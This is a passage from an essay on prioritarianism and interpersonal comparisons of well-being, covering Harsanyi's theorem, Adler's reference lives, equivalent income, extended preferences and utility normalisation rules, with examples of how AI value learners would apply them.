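This matters for engineers who apply a concave function to learned utilities. Suppose a system has perfectly inferred Ann's and Ben's vNM utilities on a common scale, with Ann at 4 and Ben at 9. If those numbers are the square roots of well-being levels of 16 and 81, the plain sum already gives a small gain in Ann's well-being 2.25 times as much weight as the same gain in Ben's. Taking the square root of the learned utilities before adding them raises this to about 3.4 times. If the learned numbers measured well-being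 directly, the same step would give Ann's gain only 1.5 times the weight of Ben's. The engineer would use the same formula in both cases and wouldn't know how much priority it gave Ann.

### Risk-impartial utilitarianism

Dietrich tries to separate welfare from attitudes to risk without asking people how large their benefits are. The method assumes that a person's attitude to risks in welfare doesn't change as their welfare rises. For example, if an even chance of welfare level 1 or 2 is as good for someone as a certain 1.4, an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as a certain 2.4.

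A person who dislikes risk and meets this condition has a vNM utility of the form −e^(−cw), where w is welfare and c is a positive constant (about 0.82 in the example). The derivation is the same as for the Kolm–Pollak family, with one person's possible outcomes in place of different people. If everyone has the same c and the same weight, Harsanyi's sum of vNM utilities is therefore a Kolm–Pollak sum of welfare, which is prioritarian. But ordinary comparisons of prospects don't determine the zero of each person's welfare, its unit or the person's attitude to risk, so fixing these takes further assumptions.

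Dietrich also presents a new version of Harsanyi's theorem, which shows that Harsanyi implicitly made society neutral to risks in welfare, even if the people in it were not. Dietrich instead proposes "risk-impartial utilitarianism", in which society adopts people's average attitude to such risks. This avoids overruling a cautious population merely because the theorist is neutral to risk.

It also has a drawback if people dislike risks to their welfare. Harsanyi's premises then require a sum of concave functions of welfare, so any rule that ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare must break one of those premises. Averaging also assumes that we can compare different people's attitudes to welfare risks, and this comparison depends on the unit of welfare. If we measured Ann's welfare in units half as large, her c would halve, although her attitude to risk had not changed.

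### Averaging learned utilities

Harsanyi's theorem closely fits a common design for AI systems. A system that maximises expected reward ranks prospects by the expected value of a vNM utility function, and inverse reinforcement learning usually treats people as roughly maximising expected reward too. If designers also want the system to respect every unanimous preference between prospects, it must rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Designers can use this argument to justify averaging and rule out many alternatives, such as always helping the person with the lowest utility.

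Harsanyi's theorem cannot be used to justify the weights. If the system had learned Ann's utilities on a scale twice as large, Y would have the higher average instead of X, although both calculations satisfy Harsanyi's premises. The theorem shows that the system should use some exchange rate between Ann's and Ben's utilities, but an equal average of separately learned utilities uses whatever rate the learning process happened to produce.

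The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the possible outcomes. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and Ben thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. They are offered a bet in which Ann gains 10 units of utility and Ben loses 10 if it rains, and the reverse happens if it stays dry. Each expects to gain 8 units, so both want the bet. But their gains and losses add up to zero whatever the weather, so a system that maximised the plain sum would assign the bet no value. Designers can reasonably ignore unanimous agreement that depends on contradictory beliefs, but to do so they need to learn what people believe separately from what they want.

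Berdoz and Wattenhofer define an aligned agent as one that maximises the expected value of a power mean over time. Setting the power q to ½ gives priority to the worse off, and the power mean in each period is then the equally distributed equivalent for the square root. If a coin toss decided which of Carlie and Dave had a learned number of 80 and which had 20, this agent would rather give both of them 46 for certain. That might be right if the numbers measured well-being and Carlie and Dave would themselves accept less to avoid the risk. But vNM utilities already include any such caution, so if the numbers were vNM utilities, the agent would be choosing a prospect that both people considered worse.

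## The view that well-being has a measure of its own

Many prioritarians think well-being is a quantity separate from vNM utility. On their view, there are facts about Ann's life that settle three things: how well off she is, how much she would gain from a change, and whether her well-being is above or below zero. Her choices are evidence of these facts, though sometimes poor evidence.

The case for this view begins with comparisons that few people doubt. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, describe Donald, who gives $5 to a charity that protects a child from malaria with a mosquito net. Donald loses much less than the child can expect to gain, and he gives because he believes this. They think any theory of well-being that denies such facts is implausible. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, discusses ordinalism, the view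 that information about people's well-being can come only from their preferences. He argues that ordinalism makes comparisons between people impossible, and concludes that we should reject ordinalism, not the comparisons.

Someone who thinks that well-being consists of pleasure can compare Ann and Ben by how much pleasure each has. Someone who thinks it consists of several goods, such as health, knowledge and friendship, must also decide how much weight to give each good. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, know of no ready-made theory for setting these weights, and prefer to let each person's own preferences determine them. They describe two methods that do this and still allow comparisons between people with different tastes.

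### Circumstances and preferences

Both methods assign a well-being number to the combination of a person's circumstances, such as income, health and leisure, and their preferences. Adler and Decancq call this combination a history. Under the Same History Principle, two people with the same circumstances and preferences are equally well off. Misery can count as a circumstance, in which case two people who are not equally miserable have different histories. This answers a follower of Robbins who might object that one of two people with the same circumstances and preferences could still be more miserable.

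The principle also lets us compare different people's gains. Suppose Ann would gain more from one change than from a second, which would take her from history X to history Y. If the second change would also take Ben from X to Y, then Ann's gain from the first change is larger than Ben's gain from the second.

Under the Deference Principle, if someone prefers one set of circumstances to another, the first is better for anyone with those preferences. Adler and Decancq defend this on grounds of autonomy, since a planner who ranked the circumstances differently would be overriding people's judgment about their own lives. They apply the principle only to "laundered" preferences, which exclude the effects of misinformation and inconsistency, and sometimes sadistic desires. Someone who wants a drink because he doesn't know it contains poison therefore isn't better off with it.

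Neither principle tells us whether Ann is better off than Ben when their preferences differ. The two methods answer that question in different ways.

### Calibrating vNM utility with two reference lives

Matthew Adler developed the vNM approach from Harsanyi's work. It imagines a deliberator who judges how good different histories are, and makes two assumptions about those judgments. The deliberator follows a person's own preferences when ranking lotteries over lives that person might lead, and is neutral about risks to well-being. The second assumption is a form of Bernoulli's hypothesis. Together they imply that Ann's well-being is

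w = su + t,

where u is her vNM utility, s is a positive number and t is any number. Her choices determine u but not s or t, and Ben has his own s and t.

To fix these numbers, Adler suggests choosing a "low" life and a "high" life, each of which we judge equally good for everyone, whatever their tastes. The low life might be one of severe poverty, and the high life a long, healthy and prosperous one. We can number them 0 and 100 and rescale each person's utilities to fit.

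Suppose a system has learned how Ann and Ben rank lotteries over these two lives and the lives they would lead under X and Y. X and Y have the same utilities as before.

| Life | Ann's learned utility | Ann's well-being | Ben's learned utility | Ben's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −2 | 0 | −16 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 10 | 9 | 50 |
| Y | 4 | 30 | 4 | 40 |
| High | 18 | 100 | 34 | 100 |

For Ann, s is 5 and t is 10. For Ben, s is 2 and t is 32. Doubling Ann's learned utilities would halve her s and leave her well-being numbers unchanged, so the arbitrary scale of her learned utilities no longer matters. Ann's well-being of 10 in X means she is indifferent between her life in X and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of the high life and a 90 per cent chance of the low one.

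Moving from X to Y now gives 20 to Ann, who is worse off, and takes only 10 from Ben. Utilitarians and all prioritarians therefore prefer Y, although the raw utilities had a higher sum in X.

### Equivalent income

Marc Fleurbaey and other economists favour the equivalence approach, which relies only on ordinal preferences and does not use lotteries. In its best-known version, we choose reference conditions, such as perfect health, and find the income at which a person would consider life under those conditions as good as their present situation. This is the person's equivalent income.

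Suppose Ann and Ben have the same chronic illness. Ann earns $30,000 and would give up $18,000 of it to be healthy. Ben earns $20,000 and would give up only $4,000. Ann's equivalent income is $12,000 and Ben's is $16,000, so Ann is worse off, although she earns more and is no sicker.

If we respect people's preferences, we cannot always say that someone who has more of one good thing, and no less of any other, is better off, plausible as that seems. Ann and Ben are both ill and Ann has more money, so by this reasoning she is better off. But Ann finds her life exactly as good as being healthy with $12,000, and Ben finds his exactly as good as being healthy with $16,000, so by the same reasoning Ben is better off. Ann would then be both better off and worse off than Ben. Adler and Decancq report a general proof by Fleurbaey and Alain Trannoy that this way of comparing circumstances conflicts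 with respect for preferences. We can let income decide who is better off when both people are healthy, or when both are ill, but not in both cases.

Economists have developed other versions of the approach. A money metric is the lowest income that would let someone buy a life as good as their present one at a set of reference prices. If people buy all the goods in question, and the reference prices are market prices, the money metric equals the person's income. But health and political freedom have no market price, so someone must choose a reference price for them. Ray utility instead compares each life with a share of a reference bundle of goods. If Ann finds her life as good as having half of everything in the bundle, her ray utility is 0.5.

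Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson objected to money metrics in 1988 by showing that a prioritarian sum of such numbers can fall when goods move from a richer person to a poorer one. Equivalent income has the same problem. Suppose Ben earns $50,000 and Ann earns $40,000, both still have the illness, and each dollar is worth 80 cents of income in good health to Ben but 40 cents to Ann. Their equivalent incomes are then $40,000 and $16,000. Moving $1,000 from Ben to Ann changes these to $39,200 and $16,400, and the sum of their square roots falls from 326.5 to 326.1.

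Prioritarians can reply that Pigou–Dalton concerns transfers of well-being, not money. In the example, Ben loses $800 of equivalent income and Ann gains only $400, so this isn't a pure transfer of well-being. Bosmans and colleagues similarly argued in 2018 that some transfers to the poor are too inefficient to be worthwhile. However, every such transfer counts as an improvement only under a rule that gives absolute priority to the worst off, and Fleurbaey and François Maniquet take this as a reason to adopt such a rule.

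### People with different attitudes to risk

The two methods can disagree even about people in identical circumstances. Suppose Eva and Finn rank all lives in the same order, but Eva is more cautious. Both lead the same middling life. Eva would trade it for a lottery between the high and low lives only if the chance of the high life were above 70 per cent, while Finn would accept any chance above 50 per cent. On Adler's method, Eva's well-being is 70 and Finn's is 50, so a prioritarian gives Finn's gains more weight. On the equivalence approach, they are equally well off.

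Defenders of the equivalence approach say that attitudes to risk are irrelevant here, because neither life involves any risk. Adler replies that a theory of well-being should also tell people which risks are worth taking. He relies on the principle that two lotteries are equally good if they give the same chances of the same levels of well-being.

Suppose Eva and Finn were equally well off in every life. By that principle, a coin toss between the high and low lives would then be equally good for both. But by their own preferences, the toss is exactly as good as the middling life for Finn and worse than it for Eva. This is a contradiction, since we assumed that the middling life is equally good for both. Adler concludes that people's well-being must depend on their preferences between lotteries as well as on their ordinal preferences.

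Someone who rejects Adler's conclusion can deny that we must always follow people's preferences between lotteries. Eva may simply dislike taking risks with her life. If so, 70 overstates how well off she is, and a prioritarian who relies on it gives her too little priority. The argument for 70 is only as strong as its assumption of neutrality about risks to well-being, which Adler and Decancq find intuitively plausible. Adler accepts that applying a concave g to such numbers violates ex ante Pareto, and thinks that prioritarians should reject that principle.

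The methods have sometimes given similar results. Decancq and Neumann applied both to a survey of about 20,000 people in Germany. The two measures agreed more closely with each other than with income, reported satisfaction or an objective index, both on who was worst off and on people's positions in the population. But Schokkaert and Decancq found some substantial differences when they used the two methods to judge whether Russia had made social progress between 1995 and 2005.

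### Whether the reference lives are equally good for everyone

Adler's method requires us to judge that severe poverty is exactly as bad for Ann as for Ben. The Deference Principle cannot support this judgment, because it applies only to comparisons between histories with the same preferences. The method also assumes that the difference in well-being between the low life and the high life is the same for everyone. If Ann feels everything more intensely than Ben does, the calibration removes that difference, unless intensity of feeling is one of the circumstances it describes.

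The choice of reference lives can reverse a ranking. Suppose we replace severe poverty with a life of extreme loneliness. Ben finds the two equally bad, so his numbers stay the same. But Ann thinks loneliness is much worse than poverty, and her learned utility for it is −22. Setting that life at 0 puts her at 55 in X and 65 in Y.

| Low life | Ann in X | Ben in X | Ann in Y | Ben in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
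| Severe poverty | 10 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Extreme loneliness | 55 | 50 | 65 | 40 |

Ann was worse off than Ben in both options and is now better off in both, though neither person's preferences have changed. Moving from X to Y takes 10 from Ben and gives 10 to Ann, who is already better off, so every prioritarian now prefers X.

A prioritarian might reply that we should choose a low life that is bad in every way, with poverty, loneliness and pain, so that it matters less which of these a person minds most. This makes the calibration less arbitrary, but some people may still find such a life easier to bear than others, and we would have to judge whether they are really less badly off in it.

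Changing the reference conditions can also reverse a ranking by equivalent income. In the original example, the reference condition was perfect health, and Ann and Ben had equivalent incomes of $12,000 and $16,000. If we used their chronic illness as the reference condition instead, their equivalent incomes would be their actual incomes, $30,000 and $20,000, because they already have the illness, and Ann would be ranked as better off than Ben.

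Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert prefer perfect health as the reference condition because they think it is natural to compare healthy people by income alone. In their view, preferences about health should matter only when someone's health is poor, because they then show how serious the problem is for that person. Suppose instead that illness is the reference condition, and that Ann and Ben are both healthy and earn $20,000. If Ann would need an income of $50,000 to accept the illness and Ben only $25,000, Ann counts as twice as well off. It seems strange that a healthy person should count as better off for caring more about health, though someone who values good health highly might accept it.

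This argument works less well for goods without an obvious best level. People disagree about how much leisure is ideal, for instance. Fleurbaey and others have proposed giving each person their own reference value, such as the amount of leisure they like best. This respects differences in taste, but it requires the further moral judgment that two people are equally well off if they have the same income and each has their favourite amount of leisure.

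Adler and Decancq accept that the choice of reference is normative and think an ethical theory should guide it. They add that any rule for weighing people's interests needs comparisons of some kind, so anyone who wants to use such a rule must choose a reference. This is a fair reply to people who use such rules while denying that they compare anyone, but it doesn't show that one choice of reference is correct. If well-being levels are facts about lives, as the prioritarians in this section believe, then at most one of the two calibrations of Ann's life can be right, and we need some reason to think it is the one we chose.

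### Extended preferences

Harsanyi and others hoped to find such a reason in people's preferences about being one another. Greaves and Lederman illustrate the idea with two restaurant customers, Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Besides these ordinary preferences, Makena may have an extended preference between eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. If Makena prefers the first, we could take this to show that Makena is better off with meat than Laurence is with fish. Extended preferences between lotteries would let us compare gains as well.

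Makena could never be Laurence, but Greaves and Lederman deny that this makes the preference incoherent. A deluded man called Heimson can know that Heimson is not the philosopher David Hume and still believe that he himself is Hume. If people can have beliefs of this kind about who they are, they can have preferences of this kind too. They can also prefer a situation they think is impossible, as a patient can prefer to be cured while knowing that no cure exists.

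A more serious difficulty is that people's extended preferences may differ. Harsanyi thought they could not. Suppose one person prefers a life of adventure with a taste for adventure, and another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet. Harsanyi argued that something in their genes or upbringing must have caused the difference, and that everyone would rank the lives in the same way if the description of each life included those causes. Broome replies that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Even when each life is described together with the upbringing that leads people to value it, an academic may prefer an academic life to a banker's, and a banker may prefer the reverse.

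Combining conflicting extended preferences then raises difficulties like those in Arrow's theorem. Greaves and Lederman argue that the approach would still face a serious problem even if we could overcome them. Suppose Ann and Ben each prefer living in the city to living in the country, but each thinks the other would be better off in the country. Suppose also that everyone, including Ann and Ben, would rather be Ann in the country than Ben in the city, and would rather be Ben in the country than Ann in the city. If we respect their ordinary preferences and everyone's unanimous extended preferences, we get this ranking:

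- Ann in the city is better off than Ann in the country, because Ann prefers the city.
- Ann in the country is better off than Ben in the city, because everyone would rather be Ann in the country.
- Ben in the city is better off than Ben in the country, because Ben prefers the city.
- Ben in the country is better off than Ann in the city, because everyone would rather be Ben in the country.

The ranking is circular. To prevent this, we could require everyone who imagines being Ann to adopt her ranking of her own possible lives. Greaves and Lederman find no good argument for this requirement as long as "rational" means only consistent and well informed. An academic who has a low opinion of bankers' values might prefer to be an academic even if they had a banker's tastes. If we allow such preferences, the theory no longer respects people's preferences about their own lives.

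We could instead say that a rational person who knows which lives are better will never prefer a worse one. This rules out the circle, but it also makes two lives incomparable whenever rational people have opposite preferences about them. In a country of millions, someone will probably think that education makes life worse, so we could not say that an educated life is better than an otherwise similar uneducated one. In *Well-Being and Equity*, Adler pools everyone's informed and rational extended preferences, and ranks one life at least as high as another only if all of those preferences do. That rule leaves many pairs of lives unranked unless people's preferences largely agree.

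Finally, we could count people as rational only if they all reach the same ranking. Their agreement would then settle every comparison, but the theory would be close to circular. One life would be better than another because rational people prefer it, and people would be rational partly because they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that rational people believe it, then defining rational people as those with true mathematical beliefs.

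These objections are most damaging to people who want preferences to supply every comparison. The calibration with two reference lives does not need extended preferences, since it starts from a direct judgment that certain lives are equally good for everyone. Greaves and Lederman point out that Adler had already come to treat some extended preferences as judgments about who is better off, and they argue that this abandons the attempt to derive comparisons from preferences. Prioritarians who think that well-being levels are facts about lives can accept that criticism, because they do not treat preferences as the only evidence. Greaves and Lederman also mention a little-explored alternative, in which the strength of a desire is a basic fact that we can compare between people, as when we say that one child's desire for more ice cream is stronger than another's.

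### The zero of well-being

Even if we could settle all comparisons of levels and gains, we would still lack the fixed zero that isoelastic rules need. In *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, Adler and Treich (2015) say that prioritarians who use such a rule must first "zero out" the well-being numbers or otherwise rescale them. They count this among the normative choices that utilitarians don't have to make.

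Setting the low life at 0 was only a convention. We could have numbered the low and high lives 50 and 150 without changing any comparison of levels or gains. But with the original numbers, where X puts Ann at 10 and Ben at 50, the sum of square roots weights a small gain to Ann about 2.2 times as heavily as the same gain to Ben. With the new numbers, Ann is at 60 and Ben at 100, and her gain is weighted only about 1.3 times as heavily.

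The low reference life could also serve as a meaningful zero, like the neutral life and the worst possible life we considered earlier. If it is terrible enough, few people will fall below it, whereas many more may fall below a neutral life. But a neutral life has a better claim to mark a real boundary. The choice of zero also affects how much priority people get, because under the square-root rule the weight of a small gain grows without limit as a person's level approaches zero. A prioritarian can therefore choose between the candidates by asking at what level helping someone should take precedence over almost everything else.

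Equivalent income seems to have a natural zero, which is no income. Changing from dollars to euros multiplies everyone's number by the same factor, so it doesn't affect an isoelastic rule. But a healthy person without money may still have friends and interests, and it isn't clear why their well-being should be zero. Some people may also be so ill that they would rather be healthy with no money than live as they do now, so they have no equivalent income of zero or more.

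Ordinal preferences also leave open how large a gain is. They tell us which of two situations is better for Ann, and the dollar figures and their square roots rank her situations in the same order. If we use the dollar figures, we assume that an extra $1,000 of equivalent income is an equally large gain for rich and poor. With the square roots, it is a larger gain for the poor, so even a plain sum favours giving the money to them. Adler and Decancq accept that choosing how to number the situations is a moral judgment about well-being differences as well as levels.

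Some choices don't depend on the zero. When we used severe poverty as the low life, Ann was worse off than Ben. Moving from X to Y, she gained more than he lost and still ended up below him. Every prioritarian rule ranks Y above X wherever we put the zero, provided the rule is defined for the resulting numbers. A cautious prioritarian could act on rankings that hold for every plausible zero and treat the rest as unsettled.

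### What a value learner would have to observe

An AI system that used Adler's method would need to know how each person ranks lotteries that connect their options to both reference lives. Ordinary behaviour rarely reveals these rankings. If a system watches Ann choose a route home, it may learn how much she values a view of the river compared with speed, but not how either compares with severe poverty. It would have to ask her hypothetical questions, such as whether she would exchange her life under Y for a 30 per cent chance of the high life and a 70 per cent chance of the low one. Few people have practice answering such questions.

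The system could also combine evidence from smaller choices. Adler lists existing data, including people's preferences between gambles over consumption, the value they place on small reductions in the risk of death, their decisions about work and spending, and surveys about health states and happiness. None of these covers a whole life, so the system would have to model how the parts fit together.

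Equivalent income is easier to estimate because it does not require lotteries. Economists have applied it in many studies, whereas little empirical work explicitly uses the vNM approach. A system would need to know Ann's income, health and other circumstances, and how much income she would give up for the reference conditions. It could learn almost nothing about this from annotators' choices between two answers from a language model, because people with very different incomes and health can prefer the same answer.

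Both methods also need preferences about Ann's own life that are unaffected by false beliefs or concern for other people. No system can describe her life completely, and Adler notes that preferences about simplified lives are useful only if they don't depend much on the details left out. If Ann would give up more income for good health when she has friends to enjoy it with, a model that leaves out friendship will give a wrong estimate of how badly off she is when ill.

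Prioritarians usually give weight to people's well-being over their whole lives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A medical student with no income may be among the worst off this year but among the best off over a lifetime. A system that observes people for a few weeks would therefore have to predict much of their lives before it could tell who should get priority. If Ann's tastes change, from adventure at 20 to quiet at 60, the system must also decide which preferences to use when it measures her life as a whole. Greaves and Lederman know of no satisfactory way to do this.

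## The view that comparisons can be set by a normalisation rule

Adler's method of reference lives works only if we can judge that certain lives are equally good for everyone. A normalisation rule doesn't require that judgment. It rescales each person's utilities so that some feature of them, such as the gap between the person's best and worst options, is the same size for everyone.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, distinguish three reasons for rescaling people's utilities with a normalisation rule. Someone might believe that the rescaled numbers show how people's utilities really compare. Someone else might accept that some people's preferences are far stronger than others', but think it unfair to let a "utility monster" with enormously strong preferences decide everything. A third person might think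 that there are no facts about how utilities compare, and want a procedure that all sides could accept as equitable. Whether it makes sense to give priority to people with low rescaled numbers depends on which of these reasons we have for rescaling.

### Zero–one scaling

The best-known rule assigns 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best. If u is a person's vNM utility, the new number for option x is

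(u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)).

Replacing u by au + b doesn't change the normalised utility, because b cancels in each difference and a cancels in the ratio. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, use that name for the rule that adds up the normalised utilities.

If X and Y are the only options, Ann's normalised utilities are 0 for X and 1 for Y, and Ben's are 1 for X and 0 for Y, so the totals are tied at 1. Now add an option that gives Ann 0 and Ben −1 before normalisation. Neither of them prefers it to X or Y, but Ben's original utilities now run from −1 to 9, so his 4 for Y is halfway along the range and becomes 0.5. Y wins by 1.5 to 1. If we instead add an option that gives Ann −4 and Ben 0 before normalisation, Ann's range widens and X wins.

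| Options on the list | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1 | 1 |
| X, Y and (0, −1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| X, Y and (−4, 0) | 1.5 | 1.44 |

The rule avoids Arrow's theorem because of this dependence on third options. Dhillon and Mertens prove that, when people have preferences between lotteries, relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They mainly drop the part of Arrow's independence condition that stops the social ranking from depending on how strongly people prefer one option to another.

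Börgers and Choo, in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule from Harsanyi's theorem, which does not fix how much weight each person gets. They consider a planner who can shift probability from Ann's worst option to her best, but only by shifting probability from Ben's best option to his worst. The weights can be inferred from which of these trades the planner will make. Only relative utilitarianism satisfies their three axioms for such trades. It counts a move from worst to best equally for everyone, so a shift of ten percentage points in Ann's favour exactly offsets a shift of ten against Ben.

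### Which options to count

Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore change the result without changing anyone's preferences. MacAskill and colleagues call a rule narrow if it rescales people's utilities for each decision using only that decision's options. They prove that narrow rules can produce cycles, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Under zero–one scaling, for example, when a decision has only two options, everyone gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the other, so adding up the numbers is majority voting. With Arrow's three voters, this produces the same cycle as before.

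Narrow rules also treat every decision as equally important to everyone. Suppose a system must choose between repairing Ann's roof and repainting Ben's fence. Ben's mild preference for new paint and Ann's wish to stay dry both get the full range from 0 to 1.

A broad rule instead fixes each person's scale once, using all the decisions that might arise and how probable each one is. The fence then takes up a tiny part of Ben's range and the roof a large part of Ann's. MacAskill and colleagues prefer broad rules for this reason, but concede that they are much harder to apply, because an engineer would have to know roughly where a new roof falls among everything that could happen to Ann. Alamdari and colleagues use a rule of intermediate breadth, which rescales each person's returns over all the policies open to the system but still ties the scale to one environment.

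People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. When the list included (0, −1), Y beat X by 1.5 to 1. If Ben pretended that Y was as bad for him as that option, his number for Y would fall from 0.5 to 0 and the result would be a tie. Stuart Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that people can exploit any normalisation by lying if it always selects a Pareto-optimal result and has no dictator. A system that learned from behaviour would face the same problem if people knew they were being observed, since Ben could act as if he hated Y.

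### Equal variance

Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that zero–one scaling is only one of several rules that treat people symmetrically. We could just as well give each person's worst option 0 and make the numbers for all their options add up to 1. MacAskill and colleagues reply that some symmetrical rules are still biased. Suppose one person finds nine of ten options equally good and one terrible, while another finds nine equally bad and one wonderful. Their preferences are mirror images, so they should have equal influence. But on Sen's alternative, the first person's good options get 1/9 each and the second person's wonderful option gets 1, so the gap between best and worst counts nine times as much for the second person.

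Zero–one scaling passes this test but fails another, because it depends only on the extremes. Suppose Gita sorts a hundred options into fifty that she accepts and fifty that she rejects, and cares about no other difference. Hugo loves one option, hates another, and has only slight preferences among the remaining 98, half of which are at 0.45 on the zero–one scale and half at 0.55. When Gita and Hugo disagree about two of those 98 options, she has 1 at stake and he has 0.1, so it would take eleven people like Hugo to outvote her.

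MacAskill and colleagues propose equalising the variance of each person's utilities instead. The variance is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Gita's usual stake is then 2 standard deviations and Hugo's is about 1.16, so two people like Hugo could together outweigh her.

Their main argument for this rule is geometrical. We can plot Ann's utilities for X and Y as the point (0, 4) and Ben's as (9, 4). Someone indifferent between the two options would be on the diagonal line through (0, 0) and (1, 1), and would have no influence on the decision. A person's distance from that line can therefore measure their influence. Ann's distance is 2.83 and Ben's is 3.54. However many options there are, the distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's utilities, so giving everyone an equal say in this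 sense means giving everyone's utilities the same variance.

The argument assumes that we measure distance in a straight line. If we count only the largest difference on any one option, equal distance leads back to zero–one scaling. If we add up the differences on all the options, it leads to a rule that equalises the average distance from a person's median option. MacAskill and colleagues accept that straight-line distance is not obviously the right measure.

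They therefore add an argument based on voting power, meaning how much a person can expect to gain from a tiny increase in their weight. If we measure the gain on the normalised scale, only equal variance makes it the same for everyone. If we consider only how often the extra weight would change the decision, and not how much the change would matter to the person, we instead get a rule that equalises the average gap in utility between two options drawn at random. MacAskill and colleagues only tentatively favour variance. Armstrong, who worked on the problem with them, describes the work as in a certain sense a failure because no rule stood out clearly.

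Variance also depends on how many similar options a list includes, whereas zero–one scaling does not. If the options are X, Y and (−4, 0), then in a move from X to Y Ann gains 1.22 standard deviations and Ben loses 1.36, so X wins. If we add a copy of X, Ann gains 1.41 and Ben loses 1.32, so Y wins. Weighting the options by how likely they are to arise would prevent this, because we could split one option's weight between its copies, but it requires probabilities that everyone accepts.

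### Whom a priority rule then favours

After scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1, we can apply any of the prioritarian formulas to them. When the options include (0, −1), X gives Ann and Ben (0, 1) and Y gives them (1, 0.5), so the sum of square roots is 1 for X and 1.71 for Y. Changing the units of the learned utilities doesn't affect these sums. Equal variance fixes only the unit, so we still have to choose a zero point. If we set each person's average utility across the options to zero, many options get negative numbers, which rules out the square root but not an exponential rule.

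Zero–one scaling is well defined, but it can lead a priority rule to favour the wrong person. Priority goes to whoever is furthest below their own best option, who may not be badly off. Suppose a council uses an AI system to spend a small budget. Ann sleeps rough, and the most the system can do for her is buy her a blanket, which it does. Ben owns a large house and wanted a tennis court nearby, but got a resurfaced road instead. Ann's scaled utility is 1 and Ben's is 0.25, so the square-root rule gives a small gain to Ben twice the weight of the same gain to Ann.

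A broad rule handles this case better. If the bottom of Ann's scale is freezing to death and the top is a comfortable home, a blanket still leaves her near the bottom. The rule then resembles Adler's calibration, except that it uses each person's own low and high lives instead of shared ones. This difference matters when people want very different things.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) that if well-being is nothing more than the satisfaction of preferences, zero–one scaling is the only correct way to compare people. The scale must cover everything a person has conceived of, and it must have a top and a bottom. Someone at the bottom has no satisfied preferences, so nobody else at the bottom can have fewer. Hausman doesn't appeal to fairness in this argument.

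The results are hard to believe. A person with modest desires who has nearly everything she wants scores close to 1. A person who dreams of limitless luxury scores far below 1, even if he lives in great comfort, so a prioritarian would help him first. Being able to imagine a much better life lowers a person's score. Hausman concludes that well-being cannot be the satisfaction of preferences.

Ruth Weintraub rejects Hausman's claim that there is only one correct way to compare preferences. She also argues that if a theory of well-being must yield ethically acceptable comparisons, as Hausman requires, other plausible theories fail too.

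The rule also gives equal ranges to people with unequal capacities. If Ann could feel only mild pleasure and pain while Ben could feel ecstasy and agony, a move from worst to best would count the same for both. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best would also count as much as a human's. Another participant replies that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally.

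People who want only an equitable procedure can accept all of this, because they claim only that each person should have an equal say, not that a person at 0.25 is worse off than a person at 1. This is a good answer to Hausman, but it removes the usual reason for priority, which is that the person with the lower number is worse off. A concave formula would still be useful because it favours compromise. If two people each get 0.5, the square roots add up to 1.41, but if one of them gets everything, they add up to only 1. Engineers who wanted compromise could defend the formula on those grounds, as long as they did not describe it as helping the disadvantaged.

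Equal say also has a drawback when differences of scale are real. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that combines two moral theories instead of two people's preferences. It can enter a room on the right, where one person has collapsed, or a room on the left, where there is an even chance of finding four people. Under utilitarianism, the left room scores −1 and the right room −2. Under a duty-based theory, they score −10,000 and −1,000. Even with 99 per cent of the weight on utilitarianism, the left room scores −100.99 and the right room −11.98, so the duty-based theory determines the choice.

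Zero–one scaling would reverse this, giving the left room 0.99 and the right room 0.01. But Szabo and colleagues think we cannot simply normalise such differences away, because some moral prohibitions are meant to outweigh almost everything. They keep the original numbers and propose rules that limit the influence of extreme scores, such as choosing the option with the highest weighted median. Likewise, if Ben's numbers were large because one option would leave him in agony, equalising the scales would hide the most important fact about the choice.

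### Just-noticeable differences

Another proposal takes its unit from the limits of human perception. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, but enough grains make a difference that people notice and care about. Psychologists usually define a just-noticeable difference as the smallest difference a person detects at least 75 per cent of the time. In his 1879 essay *The Hedonical Calculus*, Edgeworth proposed that just-perceivable increments of pleasure should count equally for everyone.

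Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, apply the idea to preferences. On their model, a person prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) is greater than some threshold δ. If we double u, we must also double δ, so the number of thresholds between two options stays the same. Each person's utility is weighted by 1/δ in the sum. Suppose Ann's threshold is 0.5 and Ben's is 1. Moving from X to Y gives Ann 4 units of utility, or 8 of her thresholds, and takes 5 units from Ben, or 5 of his, so Y is better. If both thresholds were 1, X would be better.

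The argument for this rule rests on an axiom that Argenziano and Gilboa call Consistency. If a change affects only one person, society should prefer it exactly when that person does, and should be indifferent when that person can't tell the difference. Society, like each person, has a threshold below which it is indifferent. A change in Ann's situation must cross society's threshold exactly when it crosses hers, whatever Ben's situation is. One noticeable step for either Ann or Ben therefore counts as one step for society, so if Ann gains 8 steps and Ben loses 5, society gains 3. Consistency thus implies that society adds up people's steps and gives each step equal weight, though only for changes that are whole numbers of steps.

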